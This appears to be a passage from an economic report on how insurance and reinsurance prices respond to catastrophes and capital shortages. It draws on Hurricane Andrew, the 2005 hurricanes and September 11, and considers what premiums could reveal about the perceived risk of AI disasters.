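The test by Boyer and colleagues was also unlikely to detect a weak cycle. They simulated samples with an eight-year cycle about as strong as the one they had fitted to the real data, which loses a quarter of its strength each year. Their methods detected it in 4% to 11% of samples, hardly more often than they would report a cycle where none existed. When the cycle lost only 1% a year and the methods were forecasting the level of the ratio, they detected it in 36% to 90% of samples, depending on the method. The results are therefore good evidence against a strong, steady cycle but little evidence for or against a weak one.

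*Underwriting Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance*, by contrast, finds a regular cycle of eight to nine years in the yearly US loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums). Using almost 30 years of quarterly data, it also reports that models forecast better when they flag the dates of catastrophes. But nobody knows those dates beforehand, so such a model is more useful for following a hard market after a disaster than for predicting when a hard market will start.

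### Whether margins fall when capital is plentiful

The capacity-constraint model does not require a regular cycle. According to *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles*, Winter's version predicts that each year's price depends only on the previous year's, though overlapping policies might make it depend on the year before that as well. After a shock, the price gradually returns to normal without overshooting, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 2.08 towards 1.60. Comparing margins directly with insurers' capital is more informative than looking for a cycle.

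*Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994) uses industry data for 1949 to 1990 to test whether changes in insurers' margins depend on capacity. The margin is the price of insurance minus all costs other than the cost of capital. As the model predicts, margins grew more when capacity was low at the start of a period and when it fell during the period. Capacity then tended to grow after margins had risen, which fits the idea that insurers rebuild their surplus from profits. In the study of four lines of insurance, Gron found that unexpected falls in capacity raised both prices and profitability.

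Margins grew in the period after a fall in capacity, but a rise in capacity generally had no significant effect on the next period's margins. This favours Gron's version of the capacity-constraint model over Winter's. In Gron's version, only hard-market premiums need correcting.

Some of this could be a simple rebound. A year of high claims reduces both capital and margins, and margins recover the next year if claims merely return to normal. But then margins should also fall after years of unusually low claims, and Gron found no clear sign of that.

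The 1980s fit poorly with the theory that plentiful capital lowers prices and so raises claims relative to premiums. *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* reports that capital and the ratio of claims to premiums moved in opposite directions in that decade. Winter's partial explanation was that the figures left out reinsurers' capital.

Browne, Hoyt and Marais (2022), in *A Reexamination of Excess Returns and the Underwriting Cycle*, used quarterly data from 1970 to 2021 for shareholder-owned US insurers. Six variables together explained 46% of the variation in the underwriting margin. One was the excess return on insurers' shares over the previous five years, which is the return beyond what their risk would justify. When it was one percentage point a year higher, the margin was 0.12 points higher. Browne and colleagues take this as support for the capacity-constraint explanation,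 reasoning that insurers write more business when they expect it to be unusually profitable. But profitable underwriting also raises share prices, so the causation could run the other way.

Browne and colleagues estimate that the margin was 0.20 points higher when insurers' surplus was one percentage point higher as a share of assets, whereas the capacity-constraint model predicts a lower margin. They suggest that customers pay more for cover from financially stronger insurers, which is the mechanism in Cummins and Danzon's model.

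The estimate also changes sign over time. It was +0.44 in 1970–1982 and −1.13 in 1983–1995, and it was not significantly different from zero in either of the two later periods. The effect of real interest rates went from −1.0 in the first period to +1.8 in the last. Because these relationships are so unstable, an observer could not use a single past coefficient to correct premiums for a change in insurers' capital.

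### Irregular swings

Boyer and Owadally argue that the shocks that move insurance prices are random, so nobody can predict the swings. Mildenhall also rejects the idea of a predictable cycle, and thinks that changes in the decade before 2018 made the swings smaller without ending them.

Irregular swings in premiums are much harder to correct for than regular ones, though they distort premiums no more. Suppose premiums move 20% either side of normal, and an observer who knows the date of the last peak corrects for a six-year cycle. If the cycle actually lasts nine years, then nine years after the peak the premium is again 20% above normal. The observer believes it is 20% below and divides by 0.8, so the corrected figure is 50% too high, compared with 20% without any correction. This mistake is easy to make, because Harrington and Niehaus's estimates of the cycle's length in the United States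 went from 6.2 to 9.6 years when their sample moved forward by only five years.

Wang and colleagues (2010), whom Boyer and Owadally cite, found that prices and profits rise faster in hard markets than they fall in soft ones. They also found that a model with abrupt switches between market states fits the data better than the two-lag model. Henriet, Klimenko and Rochet (2016) concluded that hard markets are shorter on average than soft ones, unless buyers respond very little to price. If so, a premium observed at a random date is more likely to come from a soft market.

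### Reported profit and luck in claims

These studies mostly infer prices from profits, which also depend on luck. The combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a share of premiums, can't on its own distinguish an unlucky year from a soft market, when prices are low. Suppose an insurer expects to pay 65 cents in claims and 27 cents in expenses for each dollar of premium, a combined ratio of 92%. The ratio rises to 107% if claims are 23% higher than expected. It also rises to 107% if claims are as expected but the insurer charges 19% less for the same cover and expenses stay at 27% of premium.

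In regressions by Browne and colleagues, the underwriting margin was 2.3 points lower in quarters with above-average catastrophe losses, and 6.4 points lower in such quarters in the 1996–2008 period. Most of that drop must come from claims, because insurers cannot reprice policies they have already sold. Three quarters after such losses, the margin was 1.7 points higher than otherwise. This may reflect price increases, but the data can't separate those from calmer weather.

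An industry-wide series also averages car and home insurance with catastrophe and liability cover. The capital load is a much larger part of the premium for rare, extreme losses, so the price of covering a frontier AI catastrophe could swing widely even if the industry's margin changes only modestly. Measuring that swing requires data on contracts for rare losses, with the premium and the expected loss recorded separately.

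## Reinsurance contracts before and after major hurricanes

Catastrophe reinsurance is one of the few kinds of insurance for which researchers have been able to get the prices of individual contracts and estimate their expected losses separately. The best-known study covers the period around Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida and Louisiana in August 1992 and cost insurers about $20bn. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, eight insurance companies failed, and insurers reassessed how much coastal risk they were taking. Andrew therefore reduced the capital available to insurers and also gave them new information about hurricane risk.

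Catastrophes cost US insurers $38.6bn in 1992–94, more than the $34.6bn they had cost in the previous 43 years (both in 1994 dollars). Reinsurance prices more than doubled before starting to fall. Froot and O'Connell tried to establish how much of the increase came from scarce capital and how much from revised estimates of the probability of catastrophes. They used 489 contracts that Guy Carpenter, the largest broker of US catastrophe reinsurance, had arranged for 37 insurers between 1970 and 1994.

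### Estimating the expected loss on each contract

Guy Carpenter's records gave each contract's premium, retention and limit, but not its expected loss, so Froot and O'Connell estimated it. They fitted probability curves to US catastrophe losses since 1949, adjusted for inflation and for the movement of people and property towards California, Florida and Texas. They estimated how often earthquakes, fires, hurricanes, winter storms and other windstorms occurred in each of five regions, and how much damage they did. They then simulated 1,250 years of catastrophes and calculated what each contract would have paid in each year, assuming that an insurer's share of the industry's losses in a region matched its share of catastrophe-exposed premiums there.

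An insurer with 10% of the Southeast market might buy $100m of cover for losses above $200m. A hurricane that causes $2.5bn of insured losses there costs the insurer $250m, so the contract pays $50m. A $5bn hurricane costs it $500m, and the contract pays its full limit. The contract's expected loss is its average payout over all the simulated years. Its price is the premium divided by the expected loss. The simulation also shows how much of the expected loss comes from each peril.

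The level of these prices depends heavily on the choice of curve. An earthquake that does at least $15m of insured damage has about a 0.7% chance of doing more than $15bn under the lognormal curve that Froot and O'Connell used, and a 3.7% chance under a Pareto curve, which fitted the earthquake data better. They preferred the lognormal because the Pareto seemed to make extreme losses too likely. The choice matters less for year-to-year changes in price, which they set out to explain.

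A bigger difficulty is that they fitted the curves to data that included Andrew, then applied the same curves to all 25 years. On this measure, reinsurers in the 1970s and early 1980s sometimes sold cover for less than its expected loss, perhaps because they did not yet have the evidence from later storms. By 1993 the price was five to seven times its historical average. That rise includes the effect of any increase in reinsurers' own loss estimates over those years.

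### Separating scarce capital from probability updating

Froot and O'Connell measured quantity as the expected loss that insurers passed on to reinsurers. From the mid-1980s to 1993 it fell while prices climbed. A simple rise in demand would have increased both, but probability updating could have produced the same pattern as scarce capital, so they also compared contracts with different exposure to each catastrophe:

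100 × change in log price = constant + β × (recent catastrophe losses) + γ × (recent losses, weighted by the contract's exposure to them) + error.

Losses are in billions of dollars. Scarce capital should make β positive, because it raises the price of every contract. Probability updating alone should make γ positive and leave β at zero.

With exposure measured by regional market share, the estimate of β was 1.87 (standard error 0.45), which implies that a $10bn catastrophe raised all contract prices by about 19% over the following year. The estimate of γ was 0.37 (standard error 0.26), which implies that an insurer with the entire market in the affected region would have paid only about 4% more than one with no business there.

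When exposure was measured by peril, the common effect was larger, at 41%, and γ was not positive. After a $10bn loss, the quantity of reinsurance fell by about 5% in the regional regressions and by 8% to 16% in the regressions by peril. Froot and O'Connell concluded that scarce capital explained most of the price movement.

The regional estimates support this conclusion more strongly than the estimates by peril do. Froot and O'Connell also ran regressions that let γ differ between regions or perils, since reinsurers may learn more from some catastrophes than from others. The table gives the implied rise in all contract prices after a $10bn loss, with changes in logarithms treated as percentages, as in their paper.

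| How exposure enters the regression | Losses counted over two quarters | Losses counted over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| By region, one γ for all regions | 19% | 17% |
| By region, a separate γ for each | 18% | 12% |
| By peril, one γ for all perils | 41% | 32% |
| By peril, a separate γ for each | 15% | 5% |

The standard errors in the bottom row are about 11 percentage points, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The estimates do not demonstrate a large common effect, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. Prices did respond strongly to windstorm exposure (γ = 9.3, standard error 1.8).

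The standard errors are probably too small throughout, because the 435 price changes in the regressions come from only a handful of separate episodes. Contracts renewed in the same quarter follow the same national losses, and Hurricane Andrew was by far the largest loss in the sample. Larger losses also did not have disproportionately large effects, although most models of scarce capital predict that they would.

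### Contracts with little exposure to Andrew

Froot and O'Connell also found that in the year after Hurricane Andrew, reinsurance prices rose sharply even for insurers with no business in the Southeast. When they sorted contracts by hurricane exposure, they reported the largest price increases for the least exposed contracts, which would be strong evidence against probability updating.

Froot repeated the comparison in a working paper on the catastrophe market, published later the same year, and got a different result. Prices rose 79% for the five insurers most exposed to hurricanes and 40% for the five least exposed. They rose 51% for the five insurers with the most business in the Southeast and 40% for the 14 with none.

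In both versions, prices rose a great deal on contracts with relatively little exposure. But in Froot's figures, the insurers "least exposed" to hurricanes still had 61% as much exposure as the most exposed group, and their price rise, in logarithms, was 58% as large. Reinsurers could have produced almost exactly this pattern just by raising their estimate of hurricane risk. The insurers with no business in the Southeast are a better comparison, although some of them may have covered hurricanes in Texas or the Northeast.

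Froot argued that a change in beliefs could hardly explain why prices rose most where quantities fell most. However, if the researcher's estimates of loss probabilities stay fixed, a change in beliefs also produces this pattern, most strongly on exposed contracts.

### Stein's comment and the problem of shared beliefs

The economist Jeremy Stein, whose comment appeared with Froot and O'Connell's chapter, found their conclusion convincing but worried about errors in the exposure estimates. Two insurers with equal shares of the Californian market may cover very different numbers of houses near a fault line. Such errors make the estimate of γ too small and the estimate of β too large.

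Suppose a hurricane raises prices by 40% on exposed contracts and leaves all others unchanged. If the two groups are equally large and a researcher misclassifies a quarter of each, the contracts labelled unexposed will show an average rise of 10%. This rise would look like the effect of a capital shortage, even though there was none. Stein doubted that such errors could explain the whole result. He suggested examining insurers with no business in California after an earthquake there, and called the comparison of contracts after Hurricane Andrew perhaps the most compelling evidence in the chapter.

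The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 is a rough version of Stein's test. It cost insurers about $13bn, so the regional estimate of β implies a rise of roughly 24% in all reinsurance prices. Instead, according to Froot, rates on line fell steadily from 1994. One possible reason is that new reinsurers arriving in Bermuda offset the lost capital. But retentions also rose, so the multiple stayed high until 1998.

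Even with a perfect measure of exposure, Froot and O'Connell's assumption that reinsurers learn nothing about earthquakes from a hurricane could be wrong. After a very large loss, reinsurers may conclude that their models understate extreme outcomes in general, or that builders charge far more when a whole city needs repairs, and either lesson would apply to earthquakes too.

Greater caution among insurers can affect prices in much the same way as a loss of capital. In the earlier capacity example, losing a fifth of the surplus reduced sales to 96 blocks and raised the price from 1.60 to 2.08. The same would happen if insurers lost nothing but decided after a hurricane that each unit of surplus could safely support only 1.6 blocks of any kind of cover, instead of two. Every contract would become more expensive, including those for earthquakes, so under Froot and O'Connell's test, the rise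 would count as an effect of scarce capital.

The difference matters for interpreting premiums, because in this version reinsurers have changed their view of risk, though perhaps only of how uncertain it is. An AI accident could similarly lead insurers to conclude that they had misjudged AI systems of every kind, or other technologies with a short claims history. If AI cover and earthquake cover became more expensive together, scarce capital would be the more likely cause, but the simultaneous rise would not prove it.

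### Prices compared with expected loss

In a study he called a clinical examination, Froot investigated why catastrophe cover costs so much more than its expected loss, even in calmer years. One of his cases is the reinsurance that USAA, which insures American military officers and their families, bought through catastrophe bonds.

| Year | Yearly spread paid to investors | Modelled expected loss | Multiple |
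|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 5.76% | 0.63% | 9.1 |
| 1998 | 4.13% | 0.52% | 7.9 |
| 1999 | 3.66% | 0.44% | 8.3 |

The spread fell 36% in two years, but the multiple fell only 9%, because the expected loss had fallen by 30%. The expected loss fell because the modelling company AIR had revised its hurricane model, not because USAA was insuring less property. Under the 1997 version of the model, it would have risen slightly. Froot wondered whether AIR would have made the same revisions if a major catastrophe had struck in the meantime. If modellers' estimates drift down in quiet years, dividing the premium by modelled expected loss does not remove all of the cycle.

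The California Earthquake Authority, which insures homes against earthquakes, paid a similar price for conventional reinsurance in 1996. It bought $1.05bn of cover from a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway for a yearly premium of 10.75% of the limit, which was 6.3 times the expected loss of 1.7%. Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300m relative to the stock market when it announced the deal, which suggests shareholders thought the premium was generous.

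In Froot's sample of more than 4,000 reinsurance layers, the average multiple was close to the one in the California deal, and multiples were highest on the layers least likely to pay out. The average multiple rose by about three between 1992 and 1993 alone, and by 1998 it had fallen to half its peak. Froot compared eight explanations for the high prices and for insurers' tendency to buy little cover against the largest catastrophes, and preferred costly capital and market power.

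| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinsurers lack capital | Prices stayed high for years after Andrew; other insurers paid Berkshire for the right to buy cover after a catastrophe | Prices fell sharply in 1998 although little new capital had arrived |
| Reinsurers have market power | The 1998 fall followed the arrival of catastrophe bonds, which were a new competitor but still a tiny one | At least six large reinsurers with over $7bn of capital set up in Bermuda from 1993 |
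| Reinsurance companies are a costly way to hold risk | Their shares move with the stock market although catastrophes do not, so investors want a higher return | Bermuda does not tax their profits, and good managers can choose well-priced risks |
| Trading costs are high | Reinsurance contracts are hard to resell | Brokers' fees on the California deal were under 1% of the premium |
| Insurers know more than reinsurers or take less care once covered | Reinsurers often charge more after a claim, as if recovering a loan | Multiples are highest on remote layers, where this problem should be smallest |
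| Regulators hold down insurance prices | Insurers have less money to spend on reinsurance | This reduces demand, so it cannot explain high prices |
| Governments pay for disasters afterwards | US federal disaster aid averaged $8bn a year from the late 1970s | This also reduces demand |
| People misjudge rare events or dislike unclear odds | In surveys, people charge more to bear a risk when its probability is unclear | Ignoring rare events reduces demand; Froot did not test the effect of unclear odds on prices |

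Froot also had an argument against probability updating that does not depend on comparing contracts. A reinsurer may reasonably raise its estimate of the risk after a hurricane that was thought to be rare. A few years without another should barely lower that estimate, because hurricanes of that size were unlikely anyway. Rational updating can therefore explain a jump in prices much better than the fall that follows. But modelled estimates can fall quickly during a quiet period, as the revisions to USAA's expected loss show.

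Stein also asked why, if the capital explanation is right, a reinsurer would not raise so much money at the start that no disaster could ever leave it short. For shortages to recur, capital must be expensive to hold as well as to raise. Stein suggested that it is expensive to hold because companies pay tax on the interest that idle capital earns, and because shareholders fear that managers will waste it on badly priced business. He guessed that this fear mattered at least as much as tax.

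### Later evidence from catastrophe bonds

Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, found a similar reaction to disasters in catastrophe bond prices between 2003 and 2018. He subtracted each bond's modelled expected loss from its spread and estimated how much investors charged for exposure to the disasters that dominate the market. In slides on the same research, Tomunen (2024) estimated that this charge rose from 1.1% in June 2005, two months before Hurricane Katrina, to 7.6% in June 2006, then fell to 3.8% in June 2007.

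Part of that sevenfold rise may reflect changed beliefs. Tomunen only had estimates of expected losses from when the bonds were issued, so when investors later came to think hurricanes more likely, the higher spread appeared as a higher charge for the same risk. Froot and O'Connell also held probabilities fixed, so their estimates have the same weakness. But bonds that covered only earthquakes carried a similar average charge over the whole period, 2.0% compared with 2.1% for all bonds, so worries about hurricanes and climate change cannot explain the charge as a whole.

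Reinsurance prices also reacted less to catastrophes over time. They jumped after the disasters of 2005 and 2008 but responded little to the record losses of 2017. Pension funds and other institutions had been putting money into specialist catastrophe funds, which quickly replaced the capital they lost. How much prices rise after a catastrophe therefore depends on how easily new money can enter the market, and an estimate of that rise from the period around Hurricane Andrew may be too high for a market with more sources of capital.

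### The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005

Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, and worldwide insured catastrophe losses reached a record $48bn. Yet US reinsurance prices were falling by July 2005, according to Guy Carpenter's *The World Catastrophe Reinsurance Market* (2006). Then Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma caused about $55bn of insured losses in the United States, and the worldwide total for 2005 came to $83bn. Reinsurers bore about $40bn of it. Guy Carpenter's figures for the change in average rate on line in 2006 vary enormously by region:

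| Market | Change in rate on line |
|---|---|
| Mexico | +129% |
| United States | +76% |
| Nordic countries (after a severe storm in January 2005) | +20% |
| Canada | +7.5% |
| All markets outside the United States and Mexico | +2% |

Prices also differed within the United States. Insurers with little business on the Gulf or East Coast had fairly stable conditions, and some paid less than before. The storms had no pronounced effect on casualty reinsurance prices or capacity, as Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter Issues Report on U.S. Reinsurance Renewals* (2006) reported. After Andrew, by contrast, even insurers with no business in the Southeast had paid 40% more.

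Capital was much easier to replace this time. New and existing companies raised more than $20bn by the end of 2005, including about $7bn raised by eight large new reinsurers. Guy Carpenter estimates that reinsurers' total capital grew in 2005, counting profits from other business and investments.

Many of the new companies were in Bermuda, and their founders had hoped for price rises of 30% to 40%. A broker says in PropertyCasualty360's *Reinsurance Market Remains Stable Despite Record Catastrophe Losses* (2006) that they got about 20% on average because prices in some parts of the world were flat. The article contrasts 2005 with 2001, when the September 11 attacks hit an industry that was already weak.

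By Froot and O'Connell's test, the price rises of 2006 look much more like the result of reinsurers updating their probabilities than of a general shortage of capital. But reinsurers can be short of capacity for one peril and have plenty for others. A reinsurer that already covers many houses in Florida needs more capital to add another Florida contract than to add one in Japan, because a single hurricane could trigger all its Florida contracts at once.

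Rating agencies, which judge whether insurers can pay their claims, also demanded more capital against catastrophes. One broker told PropertyCasualty360 that an extra dollar of capital no longer produced an extra dollar of capacity. Reinsurers also had to pay more for their own protection. In April 2006, contracts that paid out if an industry loss exceeded $30bn cost three times as much as before Katrina. A comparison with unaffected perils would not reveal this kind of shortage.

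Beliefs about hurricane risk had also changed. On 23 March 2006 the modelling company RMS announced that it would estimate hurricane risk for the next five years instead of using the average since 1900, because it expected warmer seas to bring more and stronger storms. The change raised modelled yearly losses by 40% on average across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% further up the East Coast. Another modelling company, AIR, kept its standard model but pointed users to an existing option for a more severe forecast. A third, EQECAT, offered a short-term view under which losses could more than double.

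Reinsurers responded before the new models came out. Insurance Journal quotes Guy Carpenter's view that the storms affected property renewals in January 2006 mostly because the market recognised that it had grossly underestimated Atlantic hurricanes, and "not via a capacity shortage".

We can roughly estimate how much of the price rise this explains. Guy Carpenter tracks the rate on line for US layers with a modelled expected loss of 1% of the limit, so changes in retentions do not distort the comparison. That rate had almost doubled by January 2006. If reinsurers privately believed the true expected loss was 1.4%, in line with RMS's later revision for the Southeast, the multiple of price to expected loss rose by about 43% rather than 100%.

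That calculation may overstate the effect of changed beliefs, because it assumes that the capital load grows in proportion to expected loss. In the $100m contract described earlier, raising the chance of loss from 2% to 2.8% with the same required return adds only about 13% to the premium. The cost of capital and other causes would then have to raise the premium by about a further 78% for it to double. If reinsurers shared EQECAT's more pessimistic view, changed beliefs could explain the entire doubling.

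## Insurance prices after the attacks of September 11, 2001

The attacks of September 11 cost insurers a great deal of capital and changed their beliefs about terrorism at the same time. Hurricane Andrew had also reduced insurers' capital and changed their beliefs about risk, but they had already been charging for hurricanes, while they had charged almost nothing for terrorism in the United States. The evidence on prices is also poorer than for Andrew. It comes mainly from surveys in which brokers reported ranges of price changes without expected losses, so individual contracts cannot be compared as Froot and O'Connell compared them.

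### An industry already losing capital

In a chapter of Liedtke and Courbage's *Insurance and September 11* (2002), Robert Hartwig, chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, estimates the insured loss at about $40bn. Life insurers owed $2.7bn of this, and other insurers owed $37.5bn, about 13% of the $298bn surplus that US property-casualty insurers held in June 2001.

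That percentage overstates the damage because European insurers and reinsurers expected to pay about half of the total. It also understates the damage because much of the $298bn belonged to companies such as State Farm that mainly insure cars and homes. Hartwig estimates that the surplus behind the commercial lines most exposed to terrorism fell from $100bn before the attacks to as little as $80bn afterwards, a loss of up to a fifth.

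Insurers were losing money on their investments at the same time. Falling share prices, poor underwriting results and other catastrophes had already reduced US insurers' surplus by $19bn in the first half of 2001. According to Liedtke and Courbage, by August 2002 the fall in the value of insurers' investments over the previous year and a half had destroyed much more capacity than the attacks.

Prices had been rising for about two years before the attacks, after a long soft market. Between 1992 and 2000 the cost of risk for US businesses fell from $8.30 to $4.83 per $1,000 of revenue. ISO, which collects data from US insurers, reports that prices on renewed commercial policies fell 2.3% in 1998, then rose 0.1% in 1999, 5.2% in 2000 and 8.9% in 2001. Three weeks before the attacks, Insurance Journal's *Rates Surge Last Quarter* (2001) described double-digit increases in five lines of insurance.

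The yearly price increase in ISO's data peaked at 12.9% in July 2002, according to ISO's *First Underwriting Profit Since 1978 and Investment Gains*. A straight line through the figures for 1999 to 2001 reaches about 13.5% by then, so the attacks had no visible effect on this measure. They may still have had one, because the 2001 average includes almost four months after the attacks, and the earlier rise might have slowed without them. But it would clearly be wrong to attribute the whole increase of 2002 to September 11.

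### Terrorism and aviation war cover

Before the attacks, ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism because they did not exclude it. Insurers had paid $510m after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and $125m after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, but still charged little or nothing for terrorism cover. An estimate of terrorism risk based on premiums in August 2001 would therefore have been close to zero.

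Reinsurers began excluding terrorism on 1 January 2002, when about 70% of their contracts had just expired. By August, 45 states had allowed primary insurers to exclude it too, although no state allowed this for workers' compensation. Owners who wanted separate terrorism cover in early 2002 could typically buy $150m or less, even for the most valuable buildings, often at an annual premium of 7% to 10% of the amount covered. A 7% premium that covered only expected losses would imply a full payout about once every 14 years. That rate is implausible for any single building, so much of the price must have reflected scarce capital and insurers' doubts about their own estimates.

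Larger limits, up to $500m, became available by mid-2002. Even so, 54% of the commercial insurance buyers in a July survey had no terrorism cover. Some could not get any, while others thought it too expensive, did not expect to be attacked or counted on government aid. The prices paid for terrorism cover therefore came from an unrepresentative group of buyers.

Airlines lost their cover faster, because their insurers could cancel war and terrorism cover with seven days' notice and did so from 25 September. Colin Williams, who coordinated the British government's replacement scheme, describes the new terms in Liedtke and Courbage's book. Insurers restored full cover for passengers for an extra $1.25 per passenger, but limited cover for people and property on the ground to $50m a year for each airline. Airlines had routinely bought liability cover with a limit of $1.5bn. Aircraft lessors and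 airports required far more than $50m, so governments provided the rest to keep airlines flying.

At first, the insurer AIG led the only private alternative, charging up to $1.85 per passenger for $950m of cover above the first $50m. By August 2002, Berkshire Hathaway and Allianz had set up competing schemes, and the price had fallen to perhaps $1.00. For an airline with 20 million passengers a year, that drop would cut the rate on line from 3.9% to 2.1%.

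*Terrorism and Insurance Markets* (2003) treats the return of this kind of cover as evidence that part of the shortage would correct itself. That is plausible, but the price per passenger could also have fallen because eleven months had passed without another such attack, because airports had tightened security, or because AIG now had competitors.

### Lines with little exposure to terrorism

Scarce capital should also have raised the price of covering risks unrelated to terrorism. Commercial vehicle insurance is a good test of this, because the attacks gave insurers no new information about how often commercial vehicles crash.

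The Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers (CIAB) asked 140 brokers in January 2002 how prices had changed over the previous three months. The table compares the share of brokers who reported price rises of more than 30% in that survey, from CIAB's *Commercial Insurance Market Index Documents Signs of Market Distress* (2002), with the share in the results for the second quarter of 2002 that Hartwig reproduces.

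| Line | Fourth quarter of 2001 | Second quarter of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella liability | 66% | 60% |
| Commercial property | 57% | 45% |
| Business interruption | 35% | 11% |
| General liability | 21% | 18% |
| Commercial vehicles | 19% | 23% |
| Workers' compensation | 18% | 22% |

Vehicle insurance prices rose by less, but 91% of brokers in the January survey reported some increase over three months, and 73% reported an increase of more than 10%. This is only moderate evidence that a shortage of capital affected the whole industry.

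Vehicle insurance was already getting more expensive before the attacks. In ISO's data, commercial vehicle liability had the largest increase of any line in 2001, at 11.6%. Hartwig also points to higher medical costs and sharply higher jury awards, which both raise the expected cost of a crash. Most brokers in CIAB's survey reported that group health premiums rose 10% to 30% over the year, and health insurers pay for much the same treatment as vehicle insurers. Falling investment returns pushed prices up further, because insurers could no longer rely on investment income to make up for low premiums.

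By the second quarter of 2002, large price increases had become less common in property and business interruption insurance, but slightly more common in vehicle insurance. If the capital lost on September 11 had been the main cause of the increases in both, they would probably have eased together. Vehicle insurance prices seem to have kept rising more because claims costs were growing and insurers were correcting the low prices of the 1990s.

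CIAB's figures do not show exactly when prices rose either. For general liability, 21% of brokers reported an increase of more than 30% over three months, and 27% reported one that large over the full year. These shares are close even though prices had been rising all year. Some brokers may have answered the three-month question by comparing each renewed policy with its price twelve months earlier.

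Umbrella liability insurance pays once a company's other liability policies are exhausted. A shortage of capital would explain the jump in its price, because capital makes up more of the price of cover for rare, large losses. But higher jury awards also affect these policies disproportionately. Suppose an umbrella policy pays the part of any award above $1m. If a typical award grows by 10%, from $1.2m to $1.32m, the umbrella insurer's payment grows by 60%, from $200,000 to $320,000.

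Scarce capital raises prices by different amounts in different lines of insurance, as the earlier reinsurance examples showed. Treating the rise in vehicle premiums as the effect of scarce capital, and any further rise in property premiums as the effect of learning about terrorism, would therefore exaggerate the learning.

Hartwig attributes about half of an estimated 30% rise in US businesses' cost of risk in 2002 to greater terrorism risk, and the rest to causes that predate the attacks. He does not explain how he divided the rise, and he does not separately estimate how much of it came from the capital that insurers lost in the attacks.

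Prices rose more in New York. The New York City Comptroller's *One Year Later* (2002) surveyed 93 insurance agents and brokers about premiums in the years before and after the attacks. The average increase went from 11.4% to 73.3% for accounts with more than $1m in premiums, and from 9.7% to 39.0% for those with less than $50,000. Brokers saw the largest increases in Manhattan high-rises, especially in or near landmarks, which suggests that beliefs about terrorism strongly affected prices.

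However, New York's prices are not directly comparable with those in other states, because New York did not let its regulated insurers exclude terrorism. Many policies there still covered terrorism after policies elsewhere had dropped it, which explains part of the price gap.

### Evidence from insurers' share prices

Share prices respond to an event within days, whereas most insurance policies renew once a year. In *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting*, Cummins and Lewis (2002) studied 43 property-casualty insurers listed in the United States. They used each insurer's returns over the 250 trading days to the end of August 2001 to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far its returns after the attacks departed from that pattern.

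Insurers' shares lost 4.7% relative to this benchmark on the first day of trading and 9.6% over the first five days. They made up most of the loss in the next five weeks, but the recovery depended on the insurer's financial strength rating:

| Rating from A.M. Best | Number of insurers | Abnormal return after the first week |
|---|---|---|
| A++ | 6 | +7.8% |
| A+ | 17 | +9.3% |
| A | 12 | −0.9% |
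| A− | 3 | −8.8% |

The difference between the top two ratings and the bottom two was statistically significant at the 1% level. One explanation is that strong insurers still had the capital to sell cover at the higher prices investors expected. Cummins and Lewis also suggest that investors were relieved that no further attack had followed, expected insurers to exclude terrorism and hoped for federal help. These factors would have helped weaker insurers too, so they explain the average recovery better than they explain the gap between ratings.

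Customers may have moved to insurers they trusted to pay, so the gap is not direct evidence that scarce capital raised premiums. Customers respond this way in Cummins and Danzon's model, where financial weakness can lower an insurer's prices.

Cummins and Lewis found clearer signs of increased uncertainty. The standard deviation of insurers' abnormal returns nearly doubled after the attacks, from 0.065 to 0.118, and was 0.128 when measured over a longer period of 21 trading days. The wider stock market showed no lasting increase. Uncertainty about insurers had risen similarly after Hurricane Andrew, but not after the Northridge earthquake. Cummins and Lewis suggest that investors learned a lot about possible losses from Andrew and the attacks, but little from Northridge because they already expected large earthquake losses.

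*Insuring September 11th* (Doherty, Lamm-Tennant and Starks, 2003) used share prices to test several models of how insurance markets recover from a loss of capital, including the capacity-constraint model. As the models predicted, insurers' share performance after the attacks was related to their net losses and to their leverage, meaning how much they owed relative to their capital. This supports a role for capital, but the insurers with the largest losses had also sold the most cover against a risk that everyone had just re-estimated. Net losses therefore partly measure how exposed each insurer was to the re-estimated risk.

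### New capital and the return of lower prices

Insurers raised new capital quickly after the attacks. Hartwig counts 40 insurers that raised $20.5bn by the end of 2001, more than half of the non-life loss. By mid-July 2002 the total had reached $28bn from 66 companies. ISO's *P/C Industry Suffers First-Ever Net Loss in 2001* (2002) reports that US insurers' surplus still fell in 2001, despite a record $11.6bn of new funds. Reinsurers' capital, by contrast, did not fall in 2005.

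Investors put billions of dollars of new money into the insurance industry after the attacks. Most of it went into specialist insurance and reinsurance where cover was short, and little went directly into terrorism insurance, so terrorism cover stayed scarce. This suggests that the main obstacles to terrorism cover were uncertainty about the risk itself and fear of losses too large for any insurer to bear.

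Price increases took much longer to fade. In ISO's data, prices were still rising 2.1% a year in September 2004, more than two years after the rate of increase peaked. In CIAB's surveys, the market peaked in the last quarter of 2001, and average increases were back to their end-1999 level by early 2004 (Claims Journal, *CIAB Survey Shows Q1 Commercial P/C Easing*, 2004). CIAB's *2005 Q1 PC Survey* (2005) found that prices fell 9.4% on average in the first quarter of 2005. Premiums rose sharply between 2000 and 2003, but the increase started before the attacks and continued long after insurers had raised new capital.

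### Measuring a new risk after its first disaster

In the $100m contract described earlier, the same premium could fit a 2% or a 6% chance of loss, depending on the return that investors required. For hurricanes, a modelling company's estimate of the chance of loss narrows that range. Insurers had no comparable model of terrorism in 2001, and both the perceived chance of loss and the required return were probably rising. The same would probably be true after a first large AI disaster, so it would not be possible to separate cleanly how much of the price rise came from a higher perceived risk and how much from a shortage of capital.

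Before the attacks, insurers covered terrorism without considering it and charged almost nothing for it. Afterwards, many buyers could not get an offer of terrorism cover at all. An index of premiums paid would not have shown this loss of cover, which was the most important change in the market.

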